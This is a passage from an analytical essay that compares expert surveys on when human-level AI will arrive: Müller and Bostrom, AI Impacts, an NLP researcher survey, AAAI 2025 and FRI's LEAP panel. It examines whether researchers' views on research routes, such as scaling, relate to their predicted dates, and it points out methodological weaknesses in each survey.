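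Comparing medians or ranks avoids most of the problem. A rank test sorts all the dates from earliest to latest and replaces each with its place in the order, so the latest date has the same influence whether it is 2200 or 4000. The test measures how often a person who ticked emulation gives an earlier date than a person who did not, across all such pairs. If there were no link, this would be expected in half of the pairs. With 49 people who ticked emulation and 120 who did not, the result becomes significant when the share reaches about 60%. The equivalent gap in years depends on how closely most of the answers cluster. If the standard deviation without the extreme answers were 25 years, for instance, a gap of about nine years would be enough. A rank test can also include people who answered "never", by putting them in joint last place.

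Even a rank test might have missed the kind of link that the group results suggest. The AGI group supplied 33 of the 49 ticks for emulation, PT-AI and EETN supplied the other 16, and TOP100 supplied none. If everyone had given the median date of their own group, the average date would be about 2043 for those who ticked emulation and about 2046 for everyone else. The ten-year difference between the two most opposed groups shrinks to three or four years across the whole sample because many members of the AGI group did not tick emulation and many people outside it gave similar dates.

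The tick boxes would have weakened any link further, because people who think embodied systems are crucial would have ticked the same box as those who think they are only useful. Suppose 20 of the 59 people who ticked the box thought HLMI was impossible without a body and therefore expected it 30 years later, while the other 39 thought embodiment would help but expected no delay. The average delay among the 59 would be only about ten years.

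### Routes and dates in the comments

Some of the comments published by PT-AI include reasons for a date, which the tick boxes could not record. Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories thought that scientists already knew the basic algorithms of more than half of the brain regions involved in high-level cognition and control, and that the principles of the rest, such as the neocortex and the hippocampus, would become clear between 2015 and 2019. He expected that many researchers would then try to implement them, and that HLMI would follow between 2017 and 2025.

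David Davenport also thought that neuroscience probably had the best chance of showing the way, but he found it difficult to predict when HLMI would appear because researchers had no sensible consensus on the right direction. He and Yamakawa could both have ticked "algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience". They would then have counted as holding the same view in the correlation, although they differed over how much of the work was already done.

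Two anonymous comments give conflicting evidence on the link Müller and Bostrom were looking for between favored approach and predicted date. One respondent thought that only automatic learning was promising and that it would mature "after many decades" with methods nobody knew yet, which fits the expected pattern of a missing discovery and a long wait. The other thought the growing recognition of embodied practices made some form of HLMI by 2050 a sound prospect. That date is close to the median of most groups, so for this person embodiment did not imply an unusually long wait. People who write comments are not a random sample, so these examples can't show how common either pattern was.

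One respondent suggested a better question, which would have asked people to describe the most probable research scenario, with approaches and major breakthroughs placed along a time axis, instead of just ticking approaches. The answers would have shown which steps each person thought necessary and how long they expected each to take. But the question would have taken much longer to answer, so fewer people would probably have answered it. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* proposes interviewing AI researchers in more depth about the approaches, which has the same advantage and drawback.

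### Answers that do not fit together

Thirty people ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, this means that HLMI will never exist, or at least that research will not bring it about. Anyone who believes this should answer "never" when asked when HLMI will reach even a 10% probability, but only two respondents did. Seven (4.1%) answered "never" at the 50% level and 28 (16.5%) at the 90% level.

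The last figure is close to 30, but a respondent who answered "never" at the 90% level only doubted that the probability of HLMI would ever reach 90%, and could still have given 2040 as the 50% date. Even if all seven people who answered "never" at the 50% level also ticked "no method", at least 23 others ticked it and either named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI or left that question blank.

Tom Ziemke's comment suggests one explanation. He wrote that the list needed an answer for people who doubt that the aim will ever be achieved, and a stronger one for people who are convinced that it won't. Without these answers, some doubters may have picked the closest one available. Others may have read the option as "no single method". Weinbaum, for example, commented that no single discipline or approach would achieve HLMI, although he expected that large-scale collaboration might. Robert Wenzel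 thought that AGI might come about more or less by accident, and people who share that view could also expect AGI without crediting any method.

This option gives reason to doubt conclusions drawn from the missing correlation, because it is the only one on the list that practically implies an answer about dates. If most people who ticked it still gave a year, then the ticks were a poor record of what respondents believed, and it is no surprise that the other 16 options didn't predict dates either. The missing correlation may also have a simpler explanation. Müller and Bostrom left "never" out of their averages, and if they left it out of the correlations too, they removed the answers in which a link would have been easiest to see.

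The 2.6% figure for Bayesian nets is also odd, because no whole number of people out of 169 gives that percentage. Four would be 2.4% and five would be 3.0%. The decimal point may be misplaced, since 44 people would be 26.0%. That would move Bayesian nets from last place to eleventh and raise the average number of ticks per person to almost five. This is only a guess, but it would also explain why a well-known method ranked below swarm intelligence.

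The results page that PT-AI published repeats the 2.6%. It also gives average probabilities for the five possible long-run effects of HLMI that add up to 110%, although the questionnaire required each person's answers to total 100% and the figures in the paper do. This is a reason to check the correlations Müller and Bostrom reported, though it doesn't show that the correlations are wrong.

According to the paper, the raw data are on a small website. In 2026 that address leads to PT-AI's *ai polls*, which contains only a reference to the paper. The results page has summary tables but no individual answers, so readers can't use it to repeat the analysis with ranks or to find the dates given by the 30 people who ticked "no method". A larger sample might also have helped. In *Questionnaire*, Müller and Bostrom (2014) invited the general public in July 2014 to answer similar questions and promised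 to post the results on the polls page, but that page no longer has any results from the public or the experts.

### Dreyfus and others who did not answer

In their invitation, Müller and Bostrom urged people to respond even if they thought the exercise was misguided. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI for decades and had given a keynote speech at the 2011 conference, refused. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote. He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI, and that even formulating such questions was biased and a waste of time.

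Dreyfus's charge of bias is less fair for the three questions about dates, since he could have answered "never" to all of them. It is fairer for the questions about superintelligence and its impact, which required respondents to assume that HLMI would exist. Ziemke, who did respond, thought that forcing this assumption on non-believers would make their answers very difficult to interpret.

The refusal also deprived the survey of one of its best examples of the link between route and date. Dreyfus rejected early dates because he thought the field's methods had failed, so for him the two beliefs were almost the same. Some people with similar views did respond. One anonymous respondent wrote that AI would go nowhere worthwhile until the field took Dreyfus's objections into account. Mark Bishop, who cited Dreyfus and the philosopher John Searle, could not seriously envisage a machine with the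 overall understanding that HLMI requires, and explained that this forced him to answer "never".

To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100 and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100. The two TOP100 members gave much earlier dates than their group, with an average 50% date of about 2025. The paper puts the PT-AI member's 50% date 9 years before the group's mean, which implies 2083, and 55 years after its median, which implies 2103, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

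Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but conceded that the sample was too small for a confident judgment. That caveat deserves more weight than the finding, because 25 of the 28 people still did not answer, and those who object to the exercise, as Dreyfus did, are the least likely to answer another email. The check also covered only dates, and Müller and Bostrom do not report which approaches the three late respondents chose.

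## The AI Impacts surveys: how much each input contributes to progress

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It asks how much inputs such as funding and data contribute to progress, whereas Müller and Bostrom's respondents could tick "faster computing hardware" but couldn't say how much it mattered. AI Impacts asks about these inputs instead of research approaches, and it also asks when HLMI will exist.

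AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 it invited researchers who had published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people (17%) responded. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added four venues, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses (15%). They believe this was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. Only 7.6% of the respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI, or something like it, would arrive.

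### Imagining half as much of each input

The exact wording is in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The first question has respondents picture a decade with "only half as much researcher effort", such as 500 researchers of the same quality instead of 1,000. They then answer the question "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" Four similar questions cover hardware, training datasets, funding and algorithms. These were the median answers in 2022:

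| Input | What respondents imagined | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | Half as many researchers | 25% |
| Computing hardware | Costs fell by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% |
| Training datasets | Half as much work on their size and availability | 50% |
| Funding | Half the budget, in universities and companies | 35% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 50% |

Each respondent saw only some of the survey's questions, so these medians come from fewer than 738 people. Grace and colleagues repeated the five questions in 2023 and published the answers as a chart. Cheaper computing again ranked first. Respondents thought all five inputs had contributed substantially, though they disagreed widely about how much each had.

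All five answers are on the same scale, which makes them easier to compare than tick-box answers. The median respondent in 2022 thought that halving the work on training data would have reduced progress twice as much as halving researcher effort. The figure for researchers implies steep diminishing returns. If 500 researchers would have achieved 75% of the progress that 1,000 did, the second 500 added only a third as much as the first. The figure for funding also suggests diminishing returns, but participants at AGI-09 seem to have expected even less from extra money. They thought $100 billion a year would bring AGI only a few years closer.

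The percentages add up to 220%, so they are not shares of the credit for AI progress. The total exceeds 100% partly because the inputs overlap. Funding pays for researchers, chips and datasets, so a respondent who imagines half the funding is also imagining less of these. The inputs also depend on one another. For example, a large dataset is of little use without the computing power to train a model on it.

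Respondents may also have overestimated the individual losses. If the losses compounded, halving all five inputs would have left 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.5 of the progress, or about 5%. That seems very little for a decade with half of each input. The calculation combines medians from different people and counts the overlap with funding twice, so it is only a rough check.

Hardware may rank first partly because of the question's wording. Respondents imagine its cost falling half as far on a logarithmic scale, which is a larger cut than it sounds. If costs fell steadily, a dollar in the imagined world would buy half as much computing as it really did midway through the period, and a quarter as much at the end. If each halving of computing per dollar removes the same fraction of progress, a fourfold cut that removes 60% of progress works out at about 37% per halving, because 0.63 × 0.63 is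 roughly 0.4. That rate would put hardware level with funding and below data and algorithms. This estimate somewhat understates the effect of hardware, because the shortfall would have built up gradually, but it shows that the ranking depends on how large a cut respondents have to imagine. The hardware question also refers to "the last n years" instead of the past decade, wording that Grace and colleagues kept so that the answers would be comparable with those from earlier surveys.

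Some respondents probably misunderstood the questions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. A respondent who answered 100% for hardware may have meant that AI would be impossible without computers, but respondents were asked to imagine only that hardware costs had fallen less. Someone who answered 0% may have meant that researchers would have found a way around the shortage, or may have given the change in some other quantity.

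### Why the answers say little about the route

The questions are about past progress, and none is about whether AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet. The closest is the one on algorithms, where AI Impacts suggests imagining "conceptual insights being half as frequent". But someone who expects scaling to produce AGI and someone who thinks the field still lacks a crucial discovery can agree that half as many insights would have meant half as much progress, because their disagreement is about what remains to be done. Respondents also have no way to say that the past decade's progress, however fast, was not progress toward general intelligence.

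Even respondents who expect an input to matter as much in the future as it did in the past also need to predict how fast it will change before they can derive a date from it. Suppose two people both think that 60% of past progress would have been lost if hardware costs had fallen half as fast on a logarithmic scale, and that HLMI is 24 years away if costs keep falling as before. The first expects costs to keep falling at that rate. The second expects them to fall half as fast, so progress will run at 40% of its old pace and HLMI will take 24 / 0.4 = 60 years. Their dates differ by 36 years even though they agree about how much hardware contributed to past progress.

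### HLMI and the full automation of labour

In all four surveys, respondents also estimated a date for one of two milestones. Some estimated when HLMI, which AI Impacts defines in terms of every task, would exist. Others estimated when full automation of labour would be possible, meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Answers | 50% chance of full automation | Answers |
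|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 259 | 2138 | 97 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 461 | 2164 | 202 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 1,714 | 2116 | 774 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | – | 2098 | – |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, whose counts for 2016 include invalid answers. The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business news article about the fourth survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent that survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The answers were 21 months old when they were published.

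The gap between the two versions was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest survey. Full automation should be possible no later than HLMI, or only slightly later, because jobs consist of tasks. If machines can do all of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply than a surgeon, it is hard to see what part of the job is left.

Grace and colleagues point out two differences between the versions that might explain the gap, though they do not know its cause. First, only the HLMI version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the full automation group may have allowed for wars or other disasters. Second, before giving a date for full automation, that group gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common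 choices in 2023 were computing and mathematical occupations, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate, and perhaps picked their own, may well give a later date than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that different participants received the two versions. So no respondent had to reconcile a date in the 2040s with one in the 2110s. Some might have revised one of the dates if they had seen both questions.

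The answer format has a smaller but still large effect. In 2023, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities predicted a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years predicted it by 2057. Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random and received 875 answers in one and 837 in the other, so the two groups almost certainly held much the same views.

These differences are much larger than the differences between groups of respondents. The largest group difference that Grace and colleagues report for this question is that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They found no significant effect of citations or time in the field, though each of the groups they compared had only 36 to 65 people. Even a 15-year difference between believers in two approaches, which most readers would consider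 important, would be smaller than the difference between the two answer formats.

Comparing answers by venue bears a little more directly on the question of approach. NeurIPS and ICML specialize in machine learning, and Grace and colleagues reached a wider range of AI specialties by adding four venues in 2023. The 50% date for HLMI differed by only about three months between respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who had not. The date for full automation differed by about six years, but based on far fewer answers. This is weak evidence about approaches, because some of the added venues also publish mainly machine learning, and a person's specialty is not necessarily the approach they expect to succeed.

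### Testing inputs against dates

Grace and colleagues do not compare respondents' answers about inputs with their predicted dates, but they have published the anonymised answers, so other researchers could. The main limit is that respondents received random subsets of the questions, so the comparison can include only those who answered both an input question and a question about dates.

In 2023, 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents (62%) gave a usable answer about HLMI. Other questions that only some respondents received got between about 300 and 1,350 answers each. If each input question got a number in that range and was assigned independently of the HLMI question, then between about 185 and 830 people answered both, roughly half of them in each answer format. Because the assignment was random, these people should hold the same range of views as the full sample, so the smaller number makes the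 test less sensitive but doesn't bias it.

A sample of this size could detect a fairly modest link. Suppose an analyst splits the respondents into two equal groups by how much progress they attributed to cheap computing, then applies the rank test described for the Müller and Bostrom survey. With 185 people, the result would be significant if members of one group gave the earlier date in about 58% of pairs made up of one person from each group. With 830 people, 54% would be enough. The comparable figure for the emulation answers in Müller and Bostrom's data was about 60%. Testing all five inputs would require a stricter significance threshold.

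The analyst could include more people by ranking each date only against others from the same version of the question. There are four versions (HLMI or full automation, each in two formats), and 2060 is late in one and early in another. A person's rank would show whether they are more or less optimistic than others who saw the same wording, which removes most of the effect of wording. Together the two date questions had 2,488 usable answers, or 90% of the sample, so the overlap with each input question would grow to between about 270 and 1,210 people.

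A rank correlation would also handle answers of "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded in 2023 as 100,000,000 years. In an ordinary correlation between inputs and years, a single such answer would outweigh all the others.

Grace and colleagues also linked respondents' own fields to a date more directly, by asking which area of AI they had worked in the longest, for how long, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area covered a quarter of the distance in five years, for example, the whole distance would take 20 years at a constant pace. The median result was 19 years, not far from the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI. The paper's formula does not subtract the years a respondent has already worked, so the remaining wait may be shorter than 19 years. Most respondents also thought progress had sped up during their careers, which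 would shorten the wait further.

An area can be a method, such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Grace and colleagues note that if a few methods are enough to automate every task, HLMI could arrive while most other methods are still far from human level. A researcher can therefore expect HLMI soon but expect little from the method they work on.

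Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, a shift too large to put down to chance, while cheaper computing ranked first among the inputs both times. Researchers as a group evidently changed their dates a great deal without changing their view of which input had mattered most. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and many respondents may have concluded that AI was further along than they had thought, whichever input they credited.

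## Two surveys on whether scaling is enough

AI Impacts asked how much computing power and data had contributed to past progress. Two other surveys asked researchers whether scaling up both would be enough in future. In 2022, 17% of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, agreed that scaling could solve practically any important problem in their field. In 2025, 76% of respondents to a broader survey thought scaling was unlikely to produce AGI. Neither survey's published results include predicted dates for AGI, so they can't show whether people who doubted scaling expected AGI later than others did.

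### What language researchers thought in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from May and June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its analysis covers 327 people who had recently co-authored at least two papers at NLP's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Of these, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the field's professional association.

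Respondents agreed or disagreed, fully or weakly, with 32 statements. There was no neutral answer, but they could call a statement ill-posed or say they knew too little. The percentages exclude those answers. Respondents also guessed what share of eligible researchers would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues averaged the guesses using each band's midpoint.

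| Statement, in short | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Some important problems will require explicit language structure based on linguistic theory | 50% | 31–38% |
| Some important problems will require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts | 51% | 32–39% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling | 72% | 58% |
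| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

The statement about scaling is easy to reject because it covers "any important real-world problem or application in NLP", and a respondent who can think of one exception should disagree. It is also about language problems, not AGI. But it allows for any computing power and data that could exist this century, so the 83% who disagreed were not just doubting what scaling could achieve in the next few years.

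Many respondents who doubted that scaling is enough still saw large models as progress toward AGI. Some 57% agreed with another statement, that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI, which respondents could define for themselves. Since 83% rejected the statement about scaling, roughly 40% or more of respondents must have held both views.

Respondents who doubted that scaling was enough did not agree on what else was needed. Only half of all respondents thought linguistic structure would be necessary, so at least about a third rejected both that view and the idea that scaling alone would be enough. Some of them may have thought better learning algorithms were needed. Respondents also chose what was most likely to produce influential advances over the next ten years, from a list that included hardware and data scaling, algorithmic improvements, and better data collection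 and labelling. The most popular answer, chosen by 33%, was better problem formulation and task design, though only 12% had expected it to be the most popular.

### What they thought their colleagues believed

Respondents overestimated support for the scaling statement by 30 percentage points, the largest error for any statement in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of large models did not reflect what NLP researchers thought. One researcher who says scaling will solve everything may attract more attention than several who quietly doubt it.

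Part of the error may come from people picking the middle band when they don't know the answer. Suppose half of the respondents correctly picked the lowest band, with a midpoint of 10%, while the other half had no idea and picked the middle one. The average guess would be 30%, even though nobody had a reason to think scaling was popular. Guesses for several other statements were also closer to the middle than the true figures. For example, 82% wanted the field to draw more on other disciplines, but the average guess was 53%.

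Ignorance can't explain the guesses about linguistic structure, however. Half of the respondents thought it necessary, so people who had no idea and picked the middle band would have been right, but the average guess was at most 38%. Respondents also thought scaling had more support than linguistic structure, when it had 33 points less.

Those who said they were completely confident in their guesses were off by an average of 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 points for those who were slightly confident. This is a problem for any survey that asks experts to predict one another's views, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, which asks panelists when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

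### Which opinions went together

Michael and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the answers to each pair of statements. Respondents who thought a text-only model could understand language were more likely to see recent models as steps toward AGI (a correlation of 0.42) and to think scaling would be enough (0.30). They were less likely to consider linguistic structure necessary (−0.38).

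With 327 people, correlations of 0.3 or more are far too strong to plausibly be due to chance, even after a Bonferroni correction for the 496 pairs of statements. Michael and colleagues describe the pattern as a contrast between optimists and pessimists about language models, but warn that individuals do not divide cleanly into two camps. The main dimension of opinion they found, which they call "scaling maximalism", accounts for only 11.7% of the variation in the data.

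Sixty-one percent of respondents in the United States thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Women were more likely than men to consider linguistic structure necessary (65% against 42%). In academia, 85% wanted more insights from other disciplines, compared with 68% in industry. None of the ten strongest correlations between demographics and opinions involves the statement about scaling. The weakest of those ten is 0.19, so views on scaling can't have been strongly linked to sector, gender or country.

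The survey would have been a good test of whether views on the route are related to predicted dates if it had also asked respondents when they expected AGI. The sample was large enough that even a rank correlation of 0.11 would have been significant. The closest substitute is a statement that automation could plausibly cause changes this century on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Of the respondents, 73% agreed, but they could have expected those changes as early as 2030 or as late as 2090.

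### The AAAI survey of 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report by a panel of 24 researchers on the future of AI research. AAAI (2025) also surveyed its wider community and received 475 responses. 67% of respondents were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students.

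The result that attracted the most attention was that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, as van der Weij noted in a forum post. The published figure combines the two answers, so a respondent who gave scaling a 40% chance and one who gave it a 1% chance could both be among the 76%.

The other published answers about AGI mostly concern what society should do about it. Van der Weij reports that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit. HackSignal's *AI Researchers Challenge Industry's Compute-Heavy Path to AGI* reports that 82% wanted AGI to be publicly owned. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, most respondents either opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control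 such systems or thought nobody could enforce a halt. Someone can hold any of these views without a firm opinion about which method will produce AGI, or when.

Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gives the main result as 76% of 475 respondents, but fewer people probably answered that question, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI. The percentages for ethics and safety, such as 58.75% and 49.38%, are consistent with a group of 160 people, about a third of the total. If the share who chose AGI was between those for embodied AI and reasoning, about 150 to 260 people answered.

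A smaller group would not undermine the finding that most respondents doubted scaling, because 160 answers from a random sample would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. Self-selection is a more serious problem. People chose whether to take part and then which topics to answer, and researchers with strong views on AGI, whether enthusiastic or dismissive, had the most reason to choose the questions about it.

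The answers to the questions on reasoning give some idea of what respondents thought was missing. Of those who answered, 61.8% estimated that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic AI techniques, such as logic-based systems. It is unclear what "50% symbolic" means, since it could refer to half of a system's code, its computation, or the ideas behind it. Still, the result suggests that many respondents expected integrative designs, which combine learning and explicit reasoning in one system and were popular at AGI-09 sixteen years earlier.

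### Academics, companies and dates

*Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’* (Barfield, 2025), an article for the news agency AFP, contrasted the result with predictions from company leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AGI could come as early as 2026. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that scaling up language models would not be enough, and Barfield presented the survey as apparent support for this view among academics.

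The AAAI survey cannot show whether the 76% who doubted that scaling is enough expected AGI later than other respondents did. A researcher who thinks that scaling alone will fail might expect somebody to find what is missing within three years, while one who thinks that it will succeed might expect the necessary power stations and chip factories to take 20 years to build. Doubters may still expect AGI later on average.

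The published results do not break down the answers about scaling by sector either, but the totals limit what the breakdown could be. Suppose the people who answered had the same mix of affiliations as the whole sample. Even if everyone outside academia doubted scaling, at least 64% of the academics (43% of the sample) must have doubted it too. Barfield is therefore probably right that most of the academic respondents were doubters. But the corporate researchers, at 19% of the sample, could all have been doubters or all have been among the 24% who did not call success unlikely, so the survey gives no evidence of a gap between academia and industry.

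If there is such a gap, it may come from the way people choose careers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to join the companies investing in them. If so, industry researchers would tend to favor scaling and give early dates because they were optimists before they were hired. Kristian Kersting, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, pointed instead to the companies' need for their large investments to pay off. In that case, some early dates from company leaders may not be sincere forecasts.

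### What counts as a current approach

The phrase "current AI approaches" could cover a narrow or a wide range of methods. Before 2024, companies improved language models mainly through pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Making the model and the collection larger is the plainest meaning of scaling. By early 2025 developers were also using three other methods:

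- reinforcement learning on reasoning, in which a model attempts problems, usually ones with checkable answers, and training strengthens the steps that led to correct ones
- tool use, in which a model runs code, searches for documents or calls other programs
- longer computation at answer time, in which a model works through many intermediate steps, or tries several solutions, before it replies

One respondent could regard all three as current approaches, since companies already sold systems that used them. Another could regard them as new ideas that the field had adopted because larger models were not enough. If both expect reinforcement learning to produce AGI, the first should say that scaling up current approaches is likely to succeed, and the second should say that it is unlikely.

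AAAI's own chapter on reasoning leaves unclear whether reasoning models count as a current approach. It describes research on "large reasoning models", and on systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods, as ways to restore rigorous guarantees to the plausible reasoning of pre-trained models. It also cites a January 2025 paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on reinforcement learning as work that combines learning and reasoning. A respondent with a similar view could count reasoning models as a departure from current approaches, even though they were already in use.

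Journalists narrowed the question in different ways. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* says respondents judged the scaling up of large language models, which leaves out robots that learn by trial and error. TechSpot refers to adding computing power and data to current AI models, which could include those robots. "Dead end" is also stronger than "unlikely", and a respondent who thought language models would be one component of AGI would probably reject the phrase. HackSignal treats longer computation at answer time as an alternative to scaling, but a company that buys more chips so its models can think for longer is also scaling.

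The meaning of AGI varied too. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, says in IBM's *Beyond big models*, "Different people mean different things when they talk about AGI."

Some respondents may also have been judging older systems. Henry Kautz, who chaired the panel's chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology. If so, some respondents could have taken "current" to mean the models of 2023, which came before reasoning models were released. AAAI could have avoided much of this ambiguity by naming the methods and asking about each separately.

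### Benchmark results since the survey

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025, four months after AAAI published its survey, a version of the company's Gemini language model solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the competition's time limit, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

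ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, came out in the same month as the AAAI report. At first, language models without extra reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in the single digits. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77%.

These large gains should worry anyone who rejected scaling in 2025 because they thought language models could not solve unfamiliar problems. The 2025 Olympiad system also worked without the formal language that AlphaProof had needed, which is evidence, at least for competition mathematics, against the view that human-level reasoning must be half or more symbolic.

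It is less clear whether the gains came from scaling current approaches. Google attributed its Olympiad result partly to new reinforcement learning techniques and to exploring several solutions in parallel. The result may suggest that the 76% were too pessimistic if these methods count as current approaches, but it may support their doubts if scaling means only building larger pre-trained models. To decide between these readings, researchers would have to know how each respondent understood the question.

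Both benchmarks also consist of short, self-contained problems with solutions that examiners can check, the kind of problem on which reinforcement learning tends to work best. Most intellectual work is less self-contained and harder to check. A scientist has to decide which problem is worth years of effort, and a manager may not learn for months whether a decision was right. A system could score 100% on both benchmarks and still be unable to do these jobs.

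The answers were also about likelihood, and the question as reported had no deadline. Suppose that in March 2025 a respondent gave scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI, which is odds of one to four. Suppose they also think progress this fast is twice as likely if scaling is enough as if it isn't. Their odds then become two to four, and the probability rises to 33%. They could still answer "unlikely" after changing their mind considerably.

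## The 2026 expert panel on what would enable or block AGI

The surveys of language researchers and of AAAI's community included questions about scaling, but their published results contain no predicted dates. In the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the same panelists estimated when AGI would exist and considered what would enable or block it by 2040.

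The summary that the Forecasting Research Institute posted on 2 June gives the predicted dates, but not the wording, options or results of the question about enablers and blockers. It refers readers to the LEAP website for question details and an analysis of panelists' written rationales. It therefore doesn't show which factors each group favored, or whether people who named a particular factor gave earlier or later dates. But the dates, together with what is known about the panel, allow a rough estimate of how large a link between factors and dates would have to be for LEAP to detect it.

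### Who is on the panel

LEAP began in June 2025, and the institute plans to run monthly waves through 2028. It recruited four kinds of experts, along with superforecasters and members of the American public. The table compares the size of the panel in late 2025 with the number who answered one wave that August and September, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

| Group | On the panel | Answered wave 2 | Turnout |
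|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 | 83% |
| AI industry | 76 | 57 | 75% |
| Economists | 68 | 60 | 88% |
| Policy researchers | 119 | 97 | 82% |
| All experts | 339 | 277 | 82% |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 | 97% |
| Public | about 1,400 | 1,022 | 73% |

These rates are much higher than the 31% in Müller and Bostrom's survey or the 15% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but the comparison favors LEAP because its rates exclude everyone who declined to join the panel.

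Many of the experts are prominent. Of the 76 computer scientists, 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions. Twenty of the 76 industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. But economists and policy researchers make up 55% of the experts, so LEAP's "median expert" is not the median AI researcher.

This may matter less than one would expect, because a person's field does little to predict their forecasts. For the first three waves, the institute compared the four kinds of experts with one another on every question that measured AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20, which the institute considers similar. If the comparisons were independent, 32 would be surprisingly many, but the same people answered all the questions, so one unusually optimistic group could produce many significant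 results.

The public group consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, so it is less typical of the public than readers might assume from its size. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, which can correct for having too few older people, for example, but probably not for an unusual interest in surveys.

Panelists can explain each forecast in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). For some questions that no measurement can settle, such as whether progress has been "rapid", panelists predict how the panel itself will later answer, so the institute can still reward accuracy.

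### The dates, with and without the condition

The AGI question is one of those that depend on the panel's later opinion. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

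To find the overall chance of AGI by a given year, one has to multiply by the 80% chance that the condition holds:

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

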